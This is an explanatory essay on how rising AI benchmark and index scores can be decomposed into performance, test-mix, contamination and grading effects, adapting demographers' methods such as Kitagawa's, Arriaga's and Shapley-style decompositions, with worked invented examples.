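# What drives rising AI benchmark scores: decomposing aggregate gains before extrapolating them

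## How AI progress is summed into one number

A benchmark is a fixed set of items that researchers use to test AI models. An item is one separately scored question or task, such as a multiple-choice question about contract law or a software bug that the model has to fix. In the simplest case, the benchmark score is the percentage of items the model gets right. Each benchmark covers a narrow range of skills, so several organisations also publish a composite index, a single number that combines the results of several benchmarks. Forecasters extend the trend in these numbers, and AI companies have written safety rules that depend on how fast AI progresses.

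A rise in such a number may mean that newer models do better at everything in the tests. It may also come from a batch of easy items, from test questions that leaked into the training data, or from a change in the tests. Demographers long ago faced a similar problem with death rates, and their methods for decomposing a change apply fairly well to AI evaluation, though not perfectly.

One reason to combine benchmarks into a composite is that a single benchmark can saturate, meaning it no longer reliably separates the best models. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, appeared in 2020. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4% on it, where random guessing gives 25%, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above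 93%, and companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores. The best score rose 42.5 points in the three years up to GPT-4 but less than four in the next two, because the test had run out of questions that better models could still gain. Measured by MMLU alone, AI progress would therefore appear to have nearly stopped in 2023.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, points out that the same thing happens at the bottom of the scale, where a bad model and a terrible one both score zero. A benchmark is informative only while models score somewhere in the middle, and they pass through that range quickly. Measuring a trend over many years therefore requires joining benchmarks together.

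### Three kinds of headline measure

The simplest way to combine benchmark scores is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, in which this independent testing company averages nine evaluations across four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), with each category given a quarter of the weight. People choose the weights, and the effect of a single question depends on both its test's weight and the number of questions in that test. CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, has 40 questions and carries 10% of the index, so one more question solved on every attempt adds a quarter of a point. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, has 3,000 questions, and its accuracy score also carries 10%, so one more right answer adds a three-hundredth of a point through accuracy, or 1/75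 as much as the physics problem.

An ability-scale index assumes that each model has a single underlying ability and each benchmark has a difficulty. It estimates both together from whatever results exist and places them on a common scale, as chess ratings can do for players and puzzles. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links 41 benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them, so it can compare an old model with a new one even when no single test is informative about both. Only the differences between models' ECI scores are meaningful. Epoch AI intends the scale to be linear, so that in theory a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it.

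A time horizon expresses an AI model's ability in hours of human work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. For GPT-5 this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The figure describes task difficulty, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as the time an AI can work unattended. Since May 2026 the page has also carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so time horizons saturate too.

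### Why the slope matters as well as the level

Each of these methods reduces a model's many successes and failures to one number. Plotting those numbers against release dates gives a trend that forecasters can extend. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. A gain of 28 points takes two years at the higher rate and almost five at the lower one. A forecaster who knows the best model's current score exactly can therefore still be wrong by years if they assume the wrong rate.

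The headline measures also differ on how much progress has sped up. Comparing successive periods, Epoch AI reports a 90% acceleration in the ECI from April 2024, alongside a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon from October of that year. Epoch AI calls the two consistent. Both show acceleration, but forecasts based on a 90% speed-up soon differ widely from those based on a 40% one.

Safety rules raise the stakes. The policies that Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare all contain a threshold for a speed-up in AI progress, which in Anthropic's case is a doubling of the rate. In November 2026 this stopped being hypothetical, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The assessment put Anthropic's pace of improvement at roughly twice what it had been. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically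 accelerating AI research right now*, took this to mean that the company had already crossed its threshold, and added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation arrives at superintelligence within a year. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.)

The factor of two is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. A value of 1.1 would leave little to explain, while 2.9 would be well past the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR had other grounds for its conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR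 considered most informative, so the benchmark slope is a large part of what outsiders can examine.

Anterola and colleagues argue that flaws in the tests matter less for a slope than for a level, because an index can miss important parts of real-world performance and still track how fast capabilities change. This is true as long as the error stays the same size. An index that overstates every model's score by five points gives the correct slope, because the five points cancel when one score is subtracted from another. If the overstatement grows from zero to five points over a year, it adds five points to the measured gain for that year. Trends are therefore distorted by errors that change over time, which can come from changes in the composition of the tests, the leakage of test items and the scoring rules.

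### The demographers' example

A country's crude death rate is the number of deaths in a year per 1,000 inhabitants. In an invented country, 80% of people are under 65 and die at a rate of 2 per 1,000, while the other 20% die at a rate of 40 per 1,000, so the crude rate is 9.6. Some decades later, better medicine has cut both rates by a tenth, to 1.8 and 36, but the older group now makes up 30% of the population. The crude rate has risen by a quarter, to about 12.1, even though the death rate fell in both age groups, because a larger share of people are now in the older group, where the death rate is higher.

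Demographers deal with this by treating each age group as a stratum, a class of cases with its own rate and its own weight in the total. Changed rates within the strata produce one part of a change in the total (the rate effect), and changed weights produce the other (the composition effect). Demographers can also recompute the later figure with the earlier age structure, which is called standardisation. In the invented country this gives about 8.6 deaths per 1,000, a tenth lower than the earlier figure, a fall that the crude rate did not show.

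A benchmark score can be decomposed in the same way as a crude death rate, with items in place of people and success in place of death. The strata are groups of items, sorted by difficulty or subject. The performance effect is the part of a score change that comes from changes in success rates within strata, and the mix effect is the part that comes from changes in the strata's weights. The mix effect can raise or lower the score. When the maintainers of an index replace items that every good model solves with harder ones, the index can fall while the models improve, much as the crude death rate rose while medicine improved.

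### Five ways to gain ten points

Suppose half of a benchmark's items are easy and half are hard. Last year's best model solved 80% of the easy items and 20% of the hard ones, for a score of 50. This year's best model scores 60. The figures are invented, and each row after the first shows a different way the score could have risen to 60.

| What happened | Easy items marked correct | Hard items marked correct | Share of easy items | Score |
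|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 80% | 20% | one half | 50 |
| Better on all items | 90% | 30% | one half | 60 |
| Better on easy items only | 100% | 20% | one half | 60 |
| More easy items in the test | 80% | 20% | two thirds | 60 |
| A fifth of the items leaked | 84% | 36% | one half | 60 |
| The grader accepts more answers | 90% | 30% | one half | 60 |

Extending the trend by another year predicts a score of 70. If the model improved on all items, that is possible, because another ten points in each group would produce it, but there would then be no room for further gains on the easy items. If the model improved only on easy items, it has no room left to improve on them, and the next ten points must come from hard items, on which it made no progress in the past year. If the score rose because the test gained more easy items, the model did not improve, and the score will keep rising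 only if the maintainers make the same change again.

Leakage, usually called contamination, is the presence of test items or close equivalents in the training data. In a milder form, soft contamination, the training data contain the same content in different wording. The leakage row in the table assumes that a fifth of the items in each group leaked and that the model answers all of those correctly. Success then rises by 16 points on hard items and only 4 on easy ones, because a memorised answer helps most where the model would otherwise have failed. To someone who looks only at each group's scores, this resembles a breakthrough on difficult problems. MMLU's faulty questions offer a rare way to detect leakage from the test itself. A model that scored well above 93% would have to match wrong entries in the answer key, and it could hardly do that so often without having seen them.

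Changes in scoring can affect results, but usually only slightly. When Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1 of its index in August, with upgraded grader models and a newer version of one test, scores rose slightly because the grading had become more robust. Changes in test conditions, such as the software that gives a model its tools or the amount of computation it may use per answer, can also raise a score while the model stays the same. The mix of tasks matters too, and METR (2026) acknowledges that the trend in its time horizon is "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

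A rise in the combined score can come from better performance, a different mix of tests, contamination, or changes in scoring and test conditions. Before extrapolating the rise, we need to estimate how much each contributed and which contributions we can reasonably expect to continue.

### Accounting and cause

That question combines two that are easy to confuse. The first is an accounting question about which items, or which changes in the weights, contributed to the ten-point gain. Anyone who has the item results and weights for both dates can calculate this once they have chosen the strata and a rule for dividing the gain. The second is a causal question about what the score would have been without the leak, which concerns a model that nobody trained.

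Breaking scores down by stratum, as in the table, cannot establish why they rose. Real improvement on all items and a more generous grader would produce identical figures in every column, and only an experiment can distinguish the two. This experiment is easy, because researchers can regrade last year's stored answers with this year's grader. The equivalent for contamination would be to retrain the same model from scratch without the leaked items. Hardly anyone outside the developer could do that with the largest models, so researchers have to estimate the effect less directly.

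Demographers face the same limit. In the invented country, the arithmetic attributes the rise in the crude death rate to ageing, but better medicine may well have caused both the ageing and the lower death rates at each age, by keeping people alive long enough to grow old. Similarly, as models improve, the easy benchmark items stop being informative and the maintainers replace them. The decomposition lists the mix effect and the performance effect separately, even though the performance effect partly caused the mix effect.

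METR's assessment of Anthropic includes both kinds of claim. One is about a slope: the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica also reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which benchmark results alone could not establish. Anthropic's threshold requires both a doubled rate of progress and a plausible case that the automation of research is causing it.

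## Splitting a change in an average score into performance and test mix

When a score is a weighted average, a change in it can be split exactly into performance and test mix. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the method in 1955 for death rates and similar proportions. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, note that it requires only the groups' shares and rates, not individual records. This suits AI evaluation because a company that keeps its test questions secret could still publish how many items of each kind the test contains and how many of them a model solved.

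### Kitagawa's formula

Divide a benchmark's items into strata, for example easy, medium and hard. Each stratum has a weight w, which is its share of the test, and a success rate p, the fraction of its items that the model solves. The score is the sum of the products over all strata:

S = Σ wp

At a later date a newer model takes a newer version of the test, with weights w′ and success rates p′. A stratum that contributed wp to the old score contributes w′p′ to the new one, and the difference between the two is

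w′p′ − wp = ½(w + w′)(p′ − p) + ½(p + p′)(w′ − w)

To check this, multiply out the right-hand side. The products of an old and a new quantity, wp′ and w′p, each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave w′p′ − wp. Adding up over all strata gives Kitagawa's formula:

S′ − S = Σ ½(w + w′)(p′ − p) + Σ ½(p + p′)(w′ − w)

The first sum is the performance effect, which multiplies each stratum's change in success by its average weight over the two dates. The second is the mix effect, which multiplies each stratum's change in weight by its average success over the same dates. Together they equal the change in the average score exactly.

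### A harder test that hides progress

In the following invented example, a benchmark's maintainers replace many easy items with hard ones while the models improve on every kind of item.

| Stratum | Weight | Success rate | Performance effect | Mix effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 → 0.3 | 0.80 → 0.98 | 0.4 × 0.18 = +0.072 | 0.89 × (−0.2) = −0.178 |
| Medium | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.40 → 0.70 | 0.3 × 0.30 = +0.090 | 0.55 × 0 = 0 |
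| Hard | 0.2 → 0.4 | 0.10 → 0.30 | 0.3 × 0.20 = +0.060 | 0.20 × 0.2 = +0.040 |
| Whole test | 1 → 1 | 0.540 → 0.624 | +0.222 | −0.138 |

The headline score rises by 0.084, or 8.4 points. The performance effect adds 22.2 points and the mix effect subtracts 13.8, so the harder mix offsets most of the progress. The corrected gain is more than two and a half times the reported one, though people tend to expect that correcting for a change in the test will shrink a gain.

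The mix column's entries for easy items (−17.8 points) and hard items (+4 points) have to be read together. Weights always add up to one, so a stratum can lose weight only if another gains it, and the effect on the score depends on the difference in success between them. Here, a fifth of the test moved from items with an average success of 0.89 to items with an average success of 0.20, which lowered the score by 0.2 × 0.69 = 0.138, or 13.8 points.

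### When both things change at once

Kitagawa also gave a version with three components. A stratum's contribution to the average can be drawn as a rectangle with width w and height p. If both sides grow, the added area consists of a strip along the top (better success at the old weight), a strip along the side (more weight at the old success rate) and a corner between them. The corner has area (w′ − w)(p′ − p), and summing this product over all strata gives the interaction term. The two-component formula splits the interaction term equally between the two effects.

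In the example the three components are +0.220, −0.140 and +0.004. The interaction is tiny because the stratum that lost weight and the stratum that gained it improved by nearly the same amount, but it can be much larger. Suppose a benchmark is half law and half coding, and last year's model solved 60% of the law items and 40% of the coding items. This year's model solves 65% and 85%, and coding now makes up 70% of the test, so the score rises from 50 to 79. The move towards coding lowers the score by four points at last year's success rates, because coding was the weaker subject, but raises it by four at this year's. Kitagawa's average of the two is exactly zero, which gives the false impression that the new mix made no difference. The three-component version gives +25 for performance, −4 for mix and +8 for the interaction, so readers can at least see that there is something to look into.

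Shorter steps reduce the problem because the corner shrinks faster than the strips and disappears in the limit. In *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, Vaupel and Canudas Romo prove a formula for the rate of change of a population average, with one term for direct change and one for changing composition. So when a benchmark has several versions, decomposing the change from each version to the next is better than comparing only the first with the last.

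### Standardisation and the choice of a task mix

A forecaster who prefers a series of comparable scores to a split can use direct standardisation, which applies the same weights to every date. With the old mix from the three-stratum example, the score rises from 54.0 to 76.0. With the new mix it rises from 40.0 to 62.4, and with equal thirds from 43.3 to 66.0. The choice of mix changes the scores by up to 14 points, but all three gains are between 22.0 and 22.7 points. Averaging the old and new weights gives a gain of 22.2 points, the same as Kitagawa's performance effect.

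The gain varies so little because all three strata improved. A standardised gain is a weighted average of the strata's gains, so here it can't be below 18 points (the gain on easy items) or above 30 (the gain on medium items), whatever the weights. If the model had become worse on one of the strata, whether the standardised score rose or fell could depend on the weights.

*Rates and Rate Standardization*, a chapter from the World Health Organization's cancer agency (IARC), presents indirect standardisation as the other basic method. This method applies a standard set of rates to a group's actual composition and compares the expected total with the observed one. In the example, applying the old model's success rates to the new test mix gives an expected score of 40.0. The new model scored 62.4, or 1.56 times as much. The only result needed from the new model is its total score, which helps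 when a developer doesn't publish results by stratum.

The best standard mix is the mix of tasks people want to use the model for, if that is known. If it isn't, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose an even spread over the difficulty range as the default in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They argue that if a new model's advantage could lie anywhere on the range, an even spread always measures its average advantage, while any other spread would, in the worst case, miss part of it. They estimated item difficulties in 25 popular benchmarks with an item response model, the kind of model behind ability-scale indices such as the ECI. In 10 of the 25, the items would have to move by at least a tenth of the difficulty range, on average, to be evenly spread.

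Sun and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an uneven spread of difficulties can distort the measured difference between two models. If the new model's advantage changes with difficulty at a rate of at most 50 points across the full range, a mismatch of a tenth of that range can distort the difference by at most 5 points. However, their default of an even spread is not enough for measuring a trend, because they rescale each benchmark's difficulties separately to run from 0 to 1. An even spread on an easy benchmark is therefore a different mix from an even spread on a hard one. To compare two versions of an index, its maintainers would need a single difficulty scale for both.

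Reweighting also cannot make up for missing items. If a benchmark has no items in some part of the difficulty range, a gain confined to that part may leave the score unchanged. Sun and colleagues show that in the worst case, no number of repeated runs will reveal the gain.

### Item features in place of strata

Items differ in several ways, such as subject, length and the tools they require. Five subjects, four lengths and three sets of tools make 60 strata, and in a test of 200 items most of these would contain only a few items. *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* (Das Gupta, 1993), a manual for the US Census Bureau, extended Kitagawa's approach to several factors. Another solution is regression, which estimates how success varies with each feature. Keiding and Clayton attribute the dominance of regression in epidemiology and the social sciences to a shift in emphasis from summarizing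 whole populations to making comparisons within groups.

The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a regression form of the decomposition in 1973, without knowing of Kitagawa's work. For a benchmark, the analyst first fits a line at each date, success = a + bx, where x is an item feature and b is the change in success for each unit of that feature. The change in average x, multiplied by a reference value of b, is the part of the score change that the change in items explains. The rest is the unexplained part, which corresponds to the performance effect.

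In the three-stratum example, difficulty x is 0 for easy items, 1 for medium and 2 for hard, and its average rises from 0.7 to 1.1. Success falls by about 0.357 per step for the old model and 0.343 for the new one, so the average slope is −0.35 and the explained part is 0.4 × (−0.35) = −0.140. That leaves +0.224 for performance. These figures differ slightly from Kitagawa's −0.138 and +0.222 because a straight line does not quite fit the three success rates. The new model's line also predicts a success rate of just over 100% on easy items, a known problem with fitting straight lines to yes-or-no outcomes.

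If the regression uses a separate yes-or-no variable for each stratum instead of a single difficulty number, it reproduces Kitagawa's result exactly. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that the Kitagawa and Oaxaca-Blinder methods coincide only in such cases, where the outcome is binary, the features are mutually exclusive categories and the regression is an ordinary linear one. Kitagawa's decomposition is therefore a special case of Oaxaca-Blinder.

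The regression form needs a reference slope. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) lists several options: the slope of either group, their simple average, an average weighted by group size and the slope from a regression on the pooled data. The choice can reverse the conclusion, as in the law and coding example. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens when comparing deaths among men and women in 139 subsets of data on intensive care patients. With linear regression, changing the reference group changed the sign of at least one component in 27 subsets, although the reversal was statistically significant in only two. With a more flexible pretrained model, the sign changed in 76 subsets, significantly so in 19, so a more sophisticated regression does not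 prevent reversals. Among patients with moderately raised heart rates, differences in condition at admission added 2.1 percentage points to men's mortality relative to women's with women as the reference, but subtracted 0.7 points with men as the reference (not statistically different from zero).

Quintero and colleagues recommend reporting both directions rather than their average, because averaging a positive and a negative figure hides the disagreement between them. The same objection applies to Kitagawa's symmetric formula, which is still a sensible default for benchmark scores but should be accompanied by the figures at the old and new weights.

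### What the strata leave inside them

The results depend on the choice of strata. If the maintainers in the three-stratum example had put easy and medium items into one group, its weight would have fallen from 0.8 to 0.6 and its success rate would have risen from 0.65 to 0.84. The performance effect would be 19.3 points instead of 22.2, and the mix effect −10.9 instead of −13.8. The total is the same, but 2.9 points move from the performance effect to the mix effect because the merged group itself became harder, with easy items falling from five eighths of it to half. With no strata, all 8.4 points would count as performance.

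Strata can also be too fine. If each item is its own stratum and the new version of the test drops half of the old items, the formula can't use the dropped items because they have no new success rate. Sorting items by how often current models solve them is circular, because a hard item that this year's models solve would move into the easy stratum, and real progress would appear as a change in mix. The difficulty labels therefore have to stay fixed between the two dates.

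Labels from question writers stay fixed, but they may not reflect how hard the questions are for models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) estimated how hard 22 AI models found each question in GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark. *New Report* describes only a weak relationship between these estimates and the writers' labels, which ranged from hard undergraduate to expert level. The median difficulty for the models was nearly the same in all three label groups, but chemistry questions were harder for them than physics or biology ones. Sorting the questions by the writers' labels would miss most changes in the benchmark's difficulty, while sorting them by subject would catch at least some.

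A combined figure can also hide movements in opposite directions. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute affects its bias about others. The combined results showed no effect. When the researchers separated ambiguous from unambiguous contexts, they found that results in the ambiguous ones had deteriorated significantly for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

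Even when the average is stable, results on single prompts may change considerably. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) studied Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which one language model judges the answers of others against a baseline. Three runs with identical instructions scored between 52.8 and 54.0, yet an average of 21.2% of the prompts switched between win, loss and tie between any two runs. Much of the change within a stratum can therefore be noise. With different judging criteria, the average moved by only half a point, but 26.9% of the results changed, 6.7 points more than repetition alone would produce.

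Even with these refinements, the split does not establish what caused the change. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, which applies the Oaxaca-Blinder method to ethnic and gender differences in the UK, notes that the unexplained part includes the contribution of unobserved factors. On a benchmark, gains from leaked items or a more generous grader therefore count towards the performance effect until separate evidence allows them to be subtracted.

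### Published uses in AI

As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply Kitagawa's formula to changes in AI models' scores. Using it on benchmark scores, as in the examples above, is an adaptation and not an established practice.

The closest case is about benchmark design. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, used a language model to classify 14,767 papers that introduced or updated tests for language models. The share of papers that use a language model as a grader rose from 25.8% in the first eight months of 2024 to 40.3% in the same months of 2026. Tests of AI agents (systems that act through tools) also grew from 9% to 28% of the papers, which might have caused the rise. Kitagawa's formula attributes only 0.56 of the 14.51 percentage points to that growth, and 13.95 to changes within the agent and non-agent groups. The change in mix had little effect because the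 two groups used such graders at similar rates.

Other researchers have applied the method to AI-related data and to human scores. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) decomposes changes in how exposed jobs are to AI. *Content vs. Form* (2026) splits the gap in essay scores between students from richer and poorer backgrounds into content, writing style and differences between graders. A separate term for graders would also be useful in AI evaluation, because benchmark maintainers sometimes change their graders. *AI Cartography* (2026) analyses AI benchmark scores, but it divides their variance among sources such as a model's architecture and the benchmark itself, which helps explain why scores differ from one another rather than why their average rose.

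*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) presents a related method for explaining why a single model performs differently in two settings. In its example, an algorithm that predicts hospital readmissions becomes less accurate when a hospital applies it only to heart failure patients. The method splits the drop into a part due to the different patients and a part due to a different relationship between patients' characteristics and readmission, with a confidence interval for each. The model stays the same in both settings, whereas a rising benchmark score usually involves a new model and sometimes a new test.

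### Uncertainty about the parts

The arithmetic is exact, but the success rates it uses come from a limited number of items. In *Standardization and decomposition of rates*, Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2000) used bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty of each component in a study of HIV among people who inject drugs. Bootstrapping draws a new sample of the same size from the original data, with replacement, so that some cases appear more than once and others not at all. The components are then recalculated, and the process is repeated, usually 50 to 200 times. The standard deviation of a component across these repetitions is its standard error. For a benchmark, the cases are items, and if both models took the same items, each item's two results have to stay together in every draw.

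By a rough calculation, the decomposition gives much stronger evidence of progress than the headline gain of 8.4 points does. Suppose each version of the three-stratum test has 200 items, the versions share no items, and each model gets one attempt at each item. If the mix of items is random, the 95% interval around the headline gain is about ±9.6 points, so the gain could be zero. If the maintainers fix the mix in advance, the interval narrows to about ±7.9. The performance effect is 22.2 points, with an interval of about ±7.4 in either case.

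The right way to draw the items depends on how the benchmark was built. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) compares three procedures on SWE-bench, a family of tests in which models fix real bugs from a set of software projects. The first draws from all tasks together, which treats the mix of projects as random. The second draws separately within each project, which keeps the mix roughly fixed. The paper's results held under both. The third makes all tasks from a project gain or lose weight together, since they may share features that suit some models better than others. Under this procedure, the group of models at the top changed in some versions of the benchmark. Two hundred bugs from a dozen projects may therefore provide much less independent evidence than two hundred unrelated bugs.

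The intervals also depend on what the score is supposed to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions that the test might have contained. For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty is whether the model would give the same answers again. For generalized accuracy, the choice of questions adds uncertainty too, so the intervals are wider. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy. A forecaster who treats a rising score as a sign of growing ability needs generalized accuracy and its wider intervals.

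Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and recommend generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. These require more assumptions than a simple average, but when the assumptions hold, they give similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals. They also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST gives the example of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models answered each question more consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. When the models judged whether logical arguments were valid, the questions were more similar in difficulty, but the answers were less consistent. Adding questions would do the most to make the first score more precise, while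 rerunning the same questions would help more with the second.

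## Splitting a change in an index that is not an average

Kitagawa's formula works because each stratum adds its weighted success rate to the score, regardless of the results in other strata. Time horizons and ability estimates lack this property. A time horizon comes from a curve fitted to all of a model's results, so the effect of one more solved task depends on that task's length and on all the other results. Demographers have the same difficulty with life expectancy, the average number of years newborns would live if one year's death rates applied throughout their lives. It depends on the death rate at every age but isn't a weighted average of those rates.

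### Arriaga's split of life expectancy by age

Lowering mortality at age 20 adds far more to life expectancy than the same reduction at 80, because people who survive their twenties go on to live through later ages. MEASURE Evaluation's *Lesson 5*, from a course on demographic methods, illustrates this with data on men and women in Costa Rica in 1960. In those data, one fewer death per 1,000 people a year at ages 20 to 24 adds about 0.22 years to life expectancy, while the same reduction at ages 80 to 84 adds about 0.005 years.

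In 1984 the demographer Eduardo Arriaga published a widely used method for splitting a difference in life expectancy into contributions from each age group. It starts from two life tables, which list how many of the original newborns reach each age, how many years they live within each age group and how many more they can expect. Each age group has two effects. The direct effect is the extra time lived within the group. The indirect effect is the number of additional survivors multiplied by the years each of them can still expect at the new death rates. The sum of the two is the group's contribution in years, and the contributions of all the groups add up to the difference in life expectancy.

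Costa Rican women could expect to live about 2.5 years longer than men. The first year of life contributed 0.71 years to this gap, and ages 1 to 4 contributed −0.17, since girls of that age died more often than boys. Ages 20 to 24 contributed 0.119 years, of which only 0.006 were direct, because nearly all the benefit of surviving those years came later.

The same formula can be applied to an AI test whose stages a model must complete in sequence, where one failure ends the attempt. This is an adaptation, not an established practice. The average number of completed stages is then a life expectancy measured in stages. Suppose the old model passes 50% of its attempts at each of three stages, so it completes 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875 stages on average. The new model passes 80% at the first and third stages and still 50% at the second, so it completes 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.32 = 1.52. Arriaga's formula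 attributes 0.570 of the 0.645 gain to the first stage and 0.075 to the third, although both pass rates rose by 30 percentage points.

Calculating backwards, from the new model to the old, gives contributions of 0.525 and 0.120. *Arriaga meets Kitagawa* (Riffe, Tursun-zade and Trias Llimós, 2024) describes this asymmetry as a lesser-known property of the method. For comparisons between groups, such as men and women, the paper averages the two directions, which here would give 0.5475 and 0.0975.

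They also combine the method with Kitagawa's for populations made up of subgroups, such as people with different levels of education. Kitagawa's formula first separates out the effect of subgroup shares, and Arriaga's formula then splits the rest by age. Analysts could apply the same two steps to an index that averages several staged tests.

### Stepwise replacement and the order problem

*Algorithm for decomposition of differences between aggregate demographic measures* (Andreev, Shkolnikov and Begun, 2002) proposes a method for any measure that can be calculated from a table of inputs. It requires two tables with the same layout, one for each date or population. The analyst replaces one cell of the first table with its value from the second, recalculates the measure and records the change as that cell's contribution. The analyst then keeps the replacement in place and repeats the step for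 each remaining cell. The contributions add up to the total change because each step starts where the previous one ended. The algorithm reproduces Arriaga's results for life expectancy when the cells are replaced in order of age. If the measure is a time horizon, the cells could be success rates on groups of tasks.

The order matters whenever the effect of one input depends on another. In an invented example, a coding benchmark's automated tests reject some correct solutions. The observed score is skill (the share of items the model solves correctly) times acceptance (the share of correct solutions that the tests accept). Over a year, skill rises from 0.60 to 0.75, and repairs to the tests raise acceptance from 0.80 to 0.96.

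| | Original tests | Repaired tests |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.480 | 0.60 × 0.96 = 0.576 |
| New model | 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.600 | 0.75 × 0.96 = 0.720 |

The score rises by 0.240. If skill changes first, skill and test repair each contribute 0.120. If skill changes last, it contributes 0.144 and test repair contributes 0.096. The 0.024 difference comes from items that needed both improvements, because only the new model solves them and only the repaired tests accept the solutions. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) shows that this joint effect always goes to the factor that changes last.

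AI researchers often avoid choosing an order by running an ablation, in which they remove one improvement at a time from the finished system. Here, undoing the gain in skill lowers the score by 0.144 and undoing the repair lowers it by 0.120. The two losses add up to 110% of the actual gain because both include the joint effect. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in economics, where contributions often depend on the order of removal and need not add up to the whole.

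### Averaging over the orders

Das Gupta's method averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors can change. With two factors that multiply, this equals the factor's change times the mean of the other factor, much as in Kitagawa's formula. Skill contributes 0.15 × 0.88 = 0.132 and test repair contributes 0.16 × 0.675 = 0.108. Each contribution includes half the joint effect.

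Three factors can change in six orders. A given factor changes first in two of them, when both others have their old values, and last in two, when both have their new values. In the remaining two, it changes second, after one of the others. Its contribution is therefore its change multiplied by a weighted average of the products of the other two factors, with a weight of one third for both old, one third for both new and one sixth for each mixed pair.

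Das Gupta's manual extends this to any function of the factors, including ratios. Among white women in the United States, births outside marriage rose from 31 per 1,000 births in 1963 to 125 in 1983. The factors are the share of women who were unmarried and the birth rates of unmarried and married women. The method attributes 33 of the 94-point increase to the larger share of unmarried women, 37 to their higher birth rate, and 24, about a quarter of the increase, to the lower birth rate of married women.

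Economists call the average over all orders the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing a coalition's gains among its members. According to *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023), averaging over orders was only a heuristic for decompositions until Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, derived it from Shapley's axioms. Applied to a benchmark, these axioms require that the contributions add up to the total, that a factor that never affects the score receives nothing, and that factors with interchangeable effects receive equal amounts. They also require that if one index is the sum of two others, its contributions are the sums of theirs. Only the average over all orders meets all four requirements.

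The axioms are sensible rules for sharing credit, but they don't describe what happened. Averaging gives "skill improved, then the maintainers repaired the tests" the same weight as the reverse order, even when the release notes show when the repair was made. Quintero and colleagues note that with only two directions, the Shapley value is the average of the two results, so their objection to averaging figures with opposite signs applies here too. In the example, skill contributes between 0.120 and 0.144 in either order, so averaging loses little information.

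The split also depends on how the factors are grouped. Suppose a time horizon doubles four times, from 1 hour to 16, with three doublings due to a better model and one to better software around it. The model adds 7 hours if it changes first and 14 if it changes last, or 10.5 on average, which leaves 4.5 for the software. Now suppose the analyst splits the model's improvement into three factors worth one doubling each. All four factors are then interchangeable, so each receives 3.75 hours, and the software's contribution falls by a sixth even though the software is the same.

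### Continuous change

Horiuchi, Wilmoth and Pletcher (2008), in *A decomposition method based on a model of continuous change*, divide the period into tiny steps. At each step, they multiply the small change in every input by the sensitivity of the measure to that input at that moment. Adding up the results along the whole path gives a line integral for each input:

f₂ − f₁ = Σ ∫ (∂f/∂xᵢ) dxᵢ

Here f is the measure and xᵢ is one of its inputs. The method takes the inputs at both dates and a path between them, and gives one contribution per input. The joint effects disappear, as Kitagawa's interaction term does when the steps get ever shorter. *Evaluation of age-specific causes of death*, which applies the method to Italian mortality from 1960 to 2015, lists two main assumptions, that the measure responds smoothly to its inputs and that the inputs change gradually.

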